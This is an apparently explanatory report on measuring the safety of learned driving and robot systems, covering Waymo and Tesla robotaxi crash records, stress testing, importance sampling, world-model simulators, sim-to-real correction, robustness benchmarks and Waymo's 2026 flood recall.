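Waymo has still not driven enough miles to compare its death rate with the national rate. Even with no deaths, it would be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. With one death, its record would still be consistent with the national rate they used. That rate is also a rough comparison, because it dates from 2013 and includes freeways and country roads.

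Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths. Its serious-injury category includes them, so at most three of the crashes in that category can have been fatal. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Level 4 cars in the federal reports through 2024.

The comparison excludes freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds, and none of the five areas gets much snow. There is also little data from each new city at first. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious-injury crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles, and Waymo had none. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same result. Crashes with milder injuries provide stronger evidence, because Waymo had about 7 of them in Atlanta, compared with about 56 expected for human drivers.

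The totals also combine all the software versions Waymo has used. In March, Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 170 million miles. In June, Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction over 220 million miles, counted to the end of March. At about 50 million miles a quarter, human drivers would have about ten serious-injury crashes each quarter, so a release as dangerous as human drivers would probably be noticed within that time. A release twice as dangerous as the one before it would probably not be, because the expected number of crashes would rise only from about 0.6 to 1.1.

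A low average can also hide a specific defect. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because faulty software made them hit chains, gates and other barriers. Such crashes may rarely injure anyone, so the recall is consistent with Waymo's good injury record.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car who could intervene. By January 2026, it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, two of them with minor injuries. Tesla had not published the mileage for that period. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) explains that the news site Electrek estimated it at about 800,000 miles by extrapolating from the company's earnings reports. That is one crash per 57,000 miles, which Fortune (2026) reported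 as nearly four times the crash rate Tesla gives for human drivers. Even if the mileage is right, 14 crashes are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

The comparison with human drivers is even less reliable. An earlier estimate in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) used one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles as the human rate. That is close to the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, but a fleet should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles, which is 3.3 per million miles. The robotaxi count also included contacts at 1 or 2 mph that few people would report to the police. Tesla had redacted the crash narratives as confidential, so nobody outside the company could tell which crashes its software had caused.

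Crash narratives made public in 2026 showed that a remote operator had been driving in at least two of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one, the operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence.

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July it claimed 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). NHTSA's data contain driverless crashes from those months, so the claim holds only if none of them counts as notable. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data through September, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The 24 happened over nearly 2 million miles, or about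 12 per million. Remote operators were driving in five of the 43. Most of the crashes were slow, with a median speed of 1 mph before impact, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026).

The 43 do not include every crash of a Tesla built as a robotaxi. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi. Four of those cars had human test drivers, so NHTSA lists their crashes with those of ordinary driver-assistance systems. One of the four was travelling at 53 mph. AutoGuide notes that Tesla redacted the narratives of all four crashes.

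Tesla's own safety report covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October 2026 and lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 crashes with a pedestrian or cyclist. But Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) found that the injury figure counts only crashes in which the robotaxi made first contact. It leaves out a crash that Waymo's rules would count, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital.

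The airbag figure is better evidence. If Tesla's estimate of 4.1 expected crashes is right, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have had only a 1.7% chance of avoiding any airbag crash. The same fleet would have had a 59% chance of avoiding any crash with a pedestrian or cyclist, so the absence of those crashes is weak evidence. The mileage is also far too small to compare serious-injury rates. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.5 serious-injury crashes in 3.1 million miles.

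### Why the raw crash rates are not comparable

In autumn 2025, Electrek compared Tesla's one crash per 62,500 miles with Waymo's one per 98,600. It calculated Waymo's figure by dividing 125 million driverless miles by 1,267 crashes in the federal data. Teoh and colleagues found that those data include duplicate reports and crashes in which a person was driving or supervising. The driverless mileage excludes the miles driven that way, so the calculation overstates Waymo's driverless crash rate. Tesla's figure understates how often its cars would crash without their human monitors, who prevented an unknown number of crashes.

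NHTSA also changed its reporting rules in June 2025, the same month Tesla launched its robotaxi service. Companies previously had to report almost any physical contact, but the new threshold is closer to what police record. Waymo's total therefore includes years of minor bumps from before Tesla had any robotaxis.

A fairer comparison would use the same type of crash in the same city, with nobody at the wheel. In Austin, Waymo has 0.24 airbag crashes per million miles, compared with 2.32 for human drivers. Tesla had driven 2.1 million driverless miles there by 18 October without an airbag crash. By the rule of three, its rate is probably below 1.4 per million. That limit is below the human rate, but Tesla's actual rate could be nearly six times Waymo's, or lower than Waymo's. The human rate is also weighted towards the streets Waymo uses, and Tesla's cars may drive on easier ones.

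### What the records say about learned systems

Waymo and Tesla both rely heavily on learning, but neither company's crash record measures how safely a neural network drives on its own. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, and the onboard layer checks the learned models' trajectories. Tesla's system uses only cameras and neural networks (Boshouwers, *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*), but remote operators sometimes take over the driving.

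Waymo's record is strong evidence that a system with learned perception and learned planning can injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers on the surface streets where it operates. It doesn't show that the learned models would be as safe without the onboard checks. When a check rejects a dangerous trajectory and the car stops safely, there is no crash to report. To find out how much of the safety comes from the models, an investigator would need to know how often the checks reject a trajectory and what would have happened otherwise.

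## Can simulation find and count rare failures?

Crash records accumulate only once a system is on the road. In a simulator, engineers can switch off a safety check and repeat the same drive, and a crash hurts nobody. They may be looking for any failure at all, which researchers call falsification, or estimating how often the system fails. One crash is enough to show that the system can fail, but it gives almost no information about how often.

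Simulating ordinary driving is a slow way to find or count rare failures. If a failure has probability p per run, n runs produce np failures on average, and the estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). To estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10%, testers would need 100 million runs. The methods below reduce the number of runs needed by concentrating on dangerous situations.

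### Searching for the likeliest crash

A tester who wants any crash at all can nearly always get one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment, which the car under test could not avoid. Developers learn little from such a crash, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

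maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where the s are successive states of the simulation, the a are disturbances such as a pedestrian's movements, and E is the set of states that count as failures.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. Each run repeats the first three of these steps until the car hits someone or time runs out:

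1. A search algorithm chooses the disturbances. For each pedestrian it sets the acceleration in two directions and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.
2. The simulator applies them. The driving software receives the distorted measurements and chooses an acceleration, and everything moves forward by one time step.
3. The algorithm receives a reward, which is lower the more unusual the disturbances were.
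4. After many runs, the algorithm shifts its choices towards those that earned higher rewards.

The reward for one step is −ln(1 + M), where M measures how far the disturbances lie from their average, in standard deviations. A run that ends without a crash also incurs a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 times the remaining distance in metres between car and pedestrian. The penalty is therefore 11,000 for a miss by one metre and 15,000 for a miss by five, which guides the search towards a crash before it has found one. Crashes differ only in their small per-step penalties, so once the search finds crashes, it moves towards the more likely ones.

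Koren and colleagues found collisions using both tree search and deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. Deep reinforcement learning found likelier collisions in fewer simulated steps. The crashes resulted from a known flaw in the driving software, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road and so could react too late to someone moving quickly from the kerb.

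The reward is a proxy for probability, and it can rank crashes wrongly. Koren and colleagues assumed that disturbances follow normal distributions, which make one disturbance of three standard deviations much less likely than three disturbances of one standard deviation each. The single large disturbance lowers the log probability by 4.5, while the three small ones lower it by 1.5 in total. But the reward deducts 1.4 for the large disturbance and 2.1 in total for the small ones, so the search favors the less likely crash.

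Adaptive stress testing needs no access to the inside of the system, so it suits learned policies as well as hand-written ones. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They also describe a version that searches for situations where a new system fails and an older one does not. This comparison is useful for driverless cars, because each software update weakens the evidence from miles driven before it.

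Lee and colleagues acknowledge that falsification generally can't prove that failures are absent, so the system may still be unsafe even if the search finds none. Finding the most likely crash also doesn't give the overall crash rate, which includes all the less likely crashes.

### Estimating a rate from dangerous situations

To estimate a rate, testers can simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let x be a scenario, P(x) its probability in real use, and f(x) equal to 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define the failure rate as the average of f over real use:

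p = Σ P(x) f(x).

Now let Q(x) be the probability with which the testers choose to simulate scenario x. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x).

This is also an average, but over scenarios drawn from Q, so testers can draw scenarios from Q, add up the weights P(x)/Q(x) of the runs that fail, and divide by the total number of runs. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every scenario that causes a failure.

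Take the braking car again, and suppose that low sun shines into its camera in 1 of every 1,000 approaches to an obstacle. The car crashes in 10% of those approaches and never in other light, so its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, testers would expect one crash, and they might easily see none or three. If they use low sun in half the runs instead, they can expect these results:

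| Light | Share in real use | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 5,000 | 500 | 1 |
| Other | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the weighted total of 1 by the 10,000 runs gives the correct rate, with a standard error of about 4% of that rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million runs to be as precise.

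The weights are only as accurate as P. If low sun actually occurs in 1 of every 100 approaches, the true crash rate is 1 in 1,000, but the testers still report 1 in 10,000 with an error of 4%. If the scenario model leaves out a danger, such as an obstacle reflected in a wet road, the estimate omits the crashes it causes.

A poor choice of Q can also mislead testers who know P exactly. Suppose the car also crashes once in every 10,000 approaches in other light, which doubles its true rate to 2 in 10,000. There is then a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 runs in other light ends in a crash, in which case the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000. A single crash in those runs would raise it to about 3 in 10,000, because that crash would have a thousand times the weight of one in low sun. Testers who concentrate on a known danger are therefore likely to miss an unknown one, and their calculated error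 won't reflect the omission.

### Traffic that provokes the test car

In real traffic, danger usually comes from a sequence of moves by several road users, so nobody can write a good Q by hand. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) has the simulated traffic learn Q. The surrounding cars drive naturally most of the time, but at a few chosen moments they make a hostile move, such as cutting in. Because the testers know how often real drivers would make the same move, they can weight the resulting crashes to keep the estimate unbiased.

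Those moments are hard to find with reinforcement learning, because nearly all driving is uneventful and gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng, his colleague Henry Liu and others proposed dense reinforcement learning to address this. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, the method removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and trains only on the dangerous moments. The team tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, with simulated vehicles added by augmented reality, and claimed that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

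If that speed-up applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough. But the speed-up is relative to simulating natural traffic, and the answer still depends on how well the simulated drivers resemble real ones. Two years later, Feng and Liu, with He and colleagues, warned that simulated tests may severely underestimate risk because the modelled vehicle and surroundings differ from the real ones. They argued for proving that the failure rate lies below a stated limit, such as one failure per 10,000 items for a robot that handles objects. They would assume the worst reasonable behaviour where people adapt to the system, since past data can't show how often pedestrians will step out once they learn that robotaxis always stop.

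*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing test scenarios from a very large study of people's everyday driving. The selection must both resemble real driving as a whole and include its high-risk corner cases. This brings P closer to real driving, but still leaves out any danger that no driver in the study met.

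### Why a good score on recorded driving can mislead

An open-loop test on recorded driving needs no simulator, but a policy that does well on it may drive badly. For example, suppose two lane-keeping policies each propose, every second, where the car should be a second later, and the tester compares these proposals with where the human driver went. The first policy is always 5 cm too far left. The second is off by 20 cm, sometimes left and sometimes right, but it always aims for the middle of the lane. The first policy looks four times as accurate on the recording.

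In a closed loop, the simulator doesn't return the car to the human driver's path after each second. If the first policy continues from wherever the car is, its errors add up. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it touches the lane marking after 17 seconds. The second policy never strays more than 20 cm.

Open-loop scores are also averages, so they can hide errors in the few decisive frames, just as a detector's accuracy can. And they penalise a policy for differing from the human driver, even when both actions are equally safe, such as waiting behind a parked lorry or overtaking it.

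Robotics has a similar problem. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* that existing tests of common-sense safety for robots ask a model for a judgement about some text, an image or a video. Such tests can miss dangers that depend on what the robot does next.

To close the loop for an image-based policy, a simulator has to produce images from positions where no camera has been. One way is to turn a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene through which the test car can take a different path. But the images break down if that path is too far from the original, because the cameras never captured those views (Waymo, 2026).

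### Learned world models as test environments

Conventional simulators calculate physics and draw the scene from digital models of objects. Someone has to build each model, and matching the images to those from a real camera can take months, according to Choromanski and colleagues. Even so, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* reports strong correlation between simulated and real performance in more than 1,500 paired evaluations, covering two types of robot and eight families of tasks. But Abuelsamen quotes a study which concluded that every existing way of simulating physical contact compromises on accuracy, robustness or efficiency. These compromises matter for a robot hand, which can move an object only by touching it.

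A world model is a learned alternative that generates what a system would observe, given states or actions. Choromanski and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained the video generator Veo 2 further on robot recordings. The resulting model takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of arm positions, and generates the video that should follow. A test begins with one real image from each of the robot's four cameras. The policy, a version of Gemini Robotics, plans a second of movement, the video model generates the resulting images, and the policy uses those to plan the next second. Once the video reaches eight seconds, a person watches it and decides whether the robot succeeded.

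The team compared eight versions of the policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison, including later tests under altered conditions. In familiar conditions, the video model ranked the eight versions accurately, but it predicted success rates that were too low.

The team then tested its best policy in altered scenes. They laid a coloured cloth in the background, added a small or a large soft toy, or asked the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. They made these changes with an image editor for the simulated trials and copied them with real props. The video model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

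The team also measured the simulator's ranking errors. For each condition, they identified the others that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and took the largest real difference in success rate between it and any of them. These values averaged 0.06, so the conditions that the simulator misordered mostly had similar real success rates.

These results are weaker evidence about safety than they look. A correlation calculated from four conditions is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to nearly 1 by the usual approximation. Correlation also ignores systematic error, so a simulator that always predicted half the true success rate would score a perfect 1. Developers could still use such a simulator to choose between two policies, but not to estimate how often a robot will fail.

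The video model did better at finding failures. The team edited hazards into scenes and looked for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still lying on it when told to close the laptop. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe way when the team set up both scenes with real props. Choromanski and colleagues don't report how many predicted failures did not occur in reality, but this matters less for falsification, because testers can check each one.

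Waymo uses the same approach for driving. It built the Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the test car's route and the position and behaviour of other road users, and they can use written instructions to set the weather and time of day. They can replay a drive to see whether the car could have safely gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also simulate things the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant. Waymo's announcement shows many realistic examples but gives no figure for how closely simulated outcomes match real ones.

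### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

A few real trials can correct the kind of systematic error that Choromanski and colleagues found. Testers run a large number of scenes in the simulator, then recreate a random sample of them in reality and measure the average difference. The corrected estimate is

success rate = (average simulated result over all scenes) + (average of real minus simulated result over the paired scenes).

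However wrong the simulator is, its error cancels out on average, because the second term measures it.

Suppose a simulated robot succeeds in 62% of 10,000 scenes. In 100 scenes that the testers also set up in reality, the real robot succeeds 70 times and the simulated one 60 times. Only the real robot succeeds in 11 of these scenes, and only the simulated one succeeds in 1. Adding the 10-point difference to the 62% gives a corrected success rate of 72%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 79%. The 100 real trials alone would give an interval of 61% to 79%. Matching the precision of the corrected estimate without the simulator would take roughly 190 real trials.

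How much testers gain depends on how often the simulated and real results agree on the same scene. If they agreed no more often than chance, adding the full difference would make the estimate less precise than one from the real trials alone. A simulator with the right average success rate can still be of little use for this purpose if it fails in the wrong scenes.

The correction is unreliable for rare failures. Suppose the simulated robot injures someone in 1 of 100,000 scenes, and neither the simulated nor the real robot injures anyone in the 100 paired scenes. The measured difference is zero, so the corrected rate equals the simulated rate. But by the rule of three, the real robot could still cause injuries in up to 3% of scenes where the simulated one causes none. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, the testers would need 300,000 real trials without an injury, as many as they would need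 without a simulator.

### Are world models accurate when something goes wrong?

The main objection to learned simulators is that they may be least accurate in the rare cases for which testers most want them. Recordings of ordinary driving show many cars braking in time and very few collisions. A world model trained on them may generate a safe continuation where a real car would have crashed. Testers can catch the opposite error, an invented crash, by checking it, but they have no reason to check a run that ended safely.

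*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence for this objection, although it describes a failure detector, not a test environment. Ward and colleagues trained a small world model on 83 successful recordings of a technician remotely steering a two-armed robot to handle cables in a data centre. The model gives an uncertainty with each prediction. In one recording not used in training, the uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped a cable, while the grippers were still visibly holding it. Treating high uncertainty as a sign of failure, they classified recordings as successful or failed with 92% accuracy. They had only 16 test recordings, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 98%.

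The alarm works because the model's predictions become unreliable near a failure. Ward and colleagues say their model approximates the robot's real behaviour only for inputs like those of successful runs. They deliberately left failures out of the training data, so a simulator trained on failures as well should do better. Their result also suggests estimating the simulator's uncertainty and discarding or rechecking runs in which it is high. That wouldn't catch wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

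Waymo's answer to the objection is that Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can draw on events that Waymo's own cars have never recorded. This is plausible for how a flooded street looks but less convincing for how far a car slides on one, because video carries little direct information about friction or force. Choromanski and colleagues found that their video model still had difficulty with contact with small objects, and in one test an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Longer simulations add another problem, because objects and visual details can drift over time. Google acknowledges that this still happens in Genie 4, the successor it introduced in October 2026, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*.

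The validation studies address only part of the objection. Choromanski and colleagues showed that a world model can rank policies and predict which changes to a scene will do most harm, but they measured ordinary failures at a tabletop over eight seconds. Their two recreated hazards show that such a model can get some dangerous cases right. Researchers have begun to test the weakness directly. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests how well world models handle failures of robot policies, and other benchmarks from that year, such as WorldSimProbe and MiraBench, test whether the generated video follows the robot's actions faithfully.

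None of this can confirm a simulated rate of one failure in a million runs, because that would require observing enough real failures to compare it with. But developers can recreate recorded crashes and near misses in simulation, with the same surroundings and software, and check whether the outcome is the same. If known crashes ended safely in the simulator, it would be unfit for counting crashes. Reproducing them all would be a demanding test, but it would cover only the kinds of crash that have already been recorded.

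## What happens in conditions unlike the training data?

Recorded crashes cover only the dangers a fleet has already encountered, and a policy's training data have the same limitation. Conditions in use always differ somewhat from the training data. This difference, called distribution shift, takes several forms, which call for different tests and remedies. The braking car can illustrate each form.

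A change in appearance alters the image but not the right action. For example, low sun or a camera knocked out of position changes nearly every pixel, but a car should still brake for an obstacle 14 metres away.

New conditions can differ from the training data in how often each situation occurs. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars that expands from Phoenix to Denver will encounter more snow. Testers can correct for this by reweighting the failure rates for snowy and dry roads, but situations that were rare in training are usually rare in testing too, so testers know their failure rates least well.

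A change in dynamics alters how the vehicle or the road responds to a command. Suppose a wet road cuts the car's maximum deceleration from 7.93 to 5 m/s², so that its stopping distance from 15 m/s grows from 14.2 to 22.5 metres. If it starts braking 15 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h), even if its distance estimates are perfect. An open-loop test can't reveal such a failure.

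The right action can also change while the scene looks the same. Drivers may turn right at a red light in most of the United States but generally not in New York City. Training a car on more data from the rest of the country would make it worse at handling red lights in the city, because it would learn the wrong action more firmly.

### How benchmarks measure the loss

A perturbation benchmark runs a policy on the same tasks with and without a controlled change, usually in simulation. If S₀ is the success rate in the original conditions and S₁ the success rate after the change, the relative performance loss is

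(S₀ − S₁) / S₀.

UniVLA, a VLA with 7.5 billion parameters, succeeds in 93.9% of rollouts on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) moved the camera far from its usual position, and UniVLA's success rate fell to 3.8%. Under strong changes in lighting, it fell only to 88.8%.

Dividing by S₀ makes it easier to compare policies with different starting success rates, but it can make a serious change look small. A policy whose success rate falls from 97.6% to 95.2% has a relative loss of only 2.5%, yet it fails twice as often.

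Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended LIBERO into LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of the objects. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used its 1,599 camera tests on the VLA π0.5. After further training with only LIBERO's usual camera position, the policy succeeded in 91.1% of ordinary rollouts but in 16.8% of those with a moved camera. Changing the camera's distance did the most harm, reducing the success rate to 1.1%. Huang and colleagues had switched off the robot's wrist camera, which LIBERO-Plus doesn't move, so a robot that used both cameras would probably do better.

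They found the same weakness in a real robot. It learned to put a battery in a box, close a laptop and take headphones off a stand, from demonstrations filmed by three cameras at once. With its camera in one of those three positions, the robot succeeded in 80 of 90 rollouts. With the camera in one of three new positions, it succeeded in 48 of 90. The Wilson intervals for the success rates are 81% to 94% and 43% to 63%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. However, three new positions are weak evidence of how the robot would do from others.

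The loss also varied by task. From the new positions, the robot still closed the laptop in 26 of 30 attempts but removed the headphones in only 5 of 30. Many of the headphone failures happened close to contact, when the robot had to line up its gripper with a thin band that some of the new views partly hid.

### When several conditions change at once

Outside a laboratory, several conditions can change at once, such as the lighting and the camera's position. Sawada and Kasahara built the LIBERO-CTRL benchmark to find out whether tests of single changes predict what happens when the changes occur together. It uses six perturbations, each at three levels of severity.

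| Perturbation | What it changes | Example at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Position and framing | Camera moved 28° around the scene |
| Lighting | Brightness, colour and direction | Light four times as bright |
| Robot | Gripper's starting position and angle | Gripper starts 21 cm away |
| Sensor | Image quality | Heavy compression of the image |
| Actuation | How the arm follows commands | Delay of 130 milliseconds |
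| Language | Wording of the instruction | Sentence completely rephrased |

Most of these perturbations change only appearance, if that includes the wording of an instruction. The robot perturbation changes the starting situation, and the actuation perturbation changes the dynamics. None of them changes what the robot is supposed to achieve, so the benchmark can't show how a policy performs when the right response is different.

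Sawada and Kasahara tested six policies on 40 tasks with 10 starting states each, or 400 configurations in all. For each configuration and severity level, they fixed one setting of every perturbation in advance. Each policy then attempted the configuration seven times with those settings, once under each of the six perturbations alone and once under all six together. That makes 2,800 rollouts per policy at each severity level. Each policy also completed 2,000 unperturbed rollouts, bringing the total for all six to 62,400.

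Because the settings match, the results show the outcome for each configuration as well as the average. An emergent failure occurs when the policy succeeds under each perturbation alone but fails when they are combined. A compensated success occurs when the policy fails under at least one perturbation alone but succeeds when they are combined.

Sawada and Kasahara illustrate the arithmetic with six invented configurations. Three of the perturbations cause one failure each, always in a different configuration, and the other three cause none. Three of the six configurations (50%) therefore pass every test in which one perturbation is applied alone. Someone who knew only the separate success rates might multiply them and predict (5/6)³, or 58%. Under all six perturbations together, two configurations (33%) succeed.

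The number of successes may have fallen from three to two because one configuration failed and nothing else changed, because two of the three failed and another succeeded (three changed outcomes), or because all three failed and two others succeeded (five changed outcomes).

The real results contain many such hidden changes. The table gives the number of configurations out of 400. The two counts for UniVLA and VLA-JEPA are calculated from the published percentages.

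| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Share of outcomes changed | Net change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 54 | 55 | 27.25% | +0.25 points |
| UniVLA, low | 66 | 50 | 29.0% | −4 points |
| π0.5, medium | 81 | 53 | 33.5% | −7 points |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 91 | 47 | 34.5% | −11 points |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the single-perturbation tests predicted the wrong outcome under combined perturbations for 109 configurations, although the predicted and actual numbers of successes differed by only one. A developer who used these tests to decide which configurations were safe would have been wrong about more than a quarter of them. The risk is clearer for VLA-JEPA at low severity. Of the 52 configurations it failed under combined perturbations, 39 had passed every single-perturbation test.

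Some of the changed outcomes may be due to luck, because three of the policies, including π0.5 and VLA-JEPA, choose their actions partly at random. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated all the perturbed rollouts for these three, the rates of emergent failure and compensated success moved by less than 3 points, but luck alone can produce rates that stable. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of failing any rollout, whatever the conditions. It will pass all six single tests in 73.5% of configurations and the combined test in 95%. The two results will disagree in 29% of configurations by luck alone, and a repetition will give about the same figure.

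But nearly all of those disagreements would be compensated successes. π0.5 and VLA-JEPA had more emergent failures at medium severity, so this kind of luck can't be the whole explanation. The results for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are stronger evidence because these models don't choose their actions at random.

The experiment doesn't show why particular outcomes changed. A different starting position might, for example, correct an error caused by the moved camera. Finding out would require testing smaller combinations of the six perturbations, which include 15 pairs and 20 groups of three.

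### Waymo's flooded roads

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood washed the car off the road.

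The car detected the water, so its perception worked at least in part. It slowed down, which would be sensible for a puddle, but here it needed to stop. Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in its filing, so outsiders can't tell whether a learned model or a hand-written rule made the decision.

Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,791 of its vehicles equipped to drive without a human. A recall is the legal procedure for dealing with a safety defect. Vehicles that run the same software have the same software defects, whereas one human driver's misjudgement of a flood doesn't make other drivers more likely to repeat it.

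Waymo applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident, so no car had to visit a workshop. It used weather controls and map changes to narrow the cars' operational design domain (ODD), excluding times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

On 20 May, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to prepare its cars for bad weather, but Carscoops reported that the company told TechCrunch the rain had fallen so fast that the car was stuck before any alert went out. Waymo's service suspensions soon extended to Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin (Miami Herald, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*).

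Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo had made its weather alerts react faster and improved its floodwater detection software. By October, Waymo said the problems were fixed. In November, several of its cars stalled during heavy rain in the San Francisco Bay Area, and it stopped service there for a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that it stopped again the following week, this time before the forecast storms arrived.

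A limit on operating conditions protects a car only if the operator can tell in time that the car is about to cross it. Waymo could prohibit driving on flooded roads, but it enforced the rule with forecasts and maps, and water can rise during a trip. Closing a region before a storm is safer, but it also cancels trips on streets that would have stayed dry, and it works only for storms that are forecast. Runtime monitors in the car are meant to detect conditions that forecasts and maps miss, by checking for unfamiliar inputs during use.

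The defect in the filing also required two conditions together, deep water and a faster road. Tests on flooded slow streets and dry fast ones might not have revealed it. In July, Waymo reported another defect of this type, driving at speed in freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every state, which narrowed its ODD again.

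### How much of the ODD have the tests covered?

Engineers can look for untested combinations of conditions before an accident reveals them. They divide each condition into ranges, called bins, and list every combination of bins. Coverage is the share of relevant combinations in which they have run at least one test. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants the tests of a learned component to cover its whole ODD, but engineers have no standard way to show this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one.

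They demonstrate it on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They use 100 bins for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds left until the closest approach, and 9 for the system's previous advice. The number of combinations is

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000.

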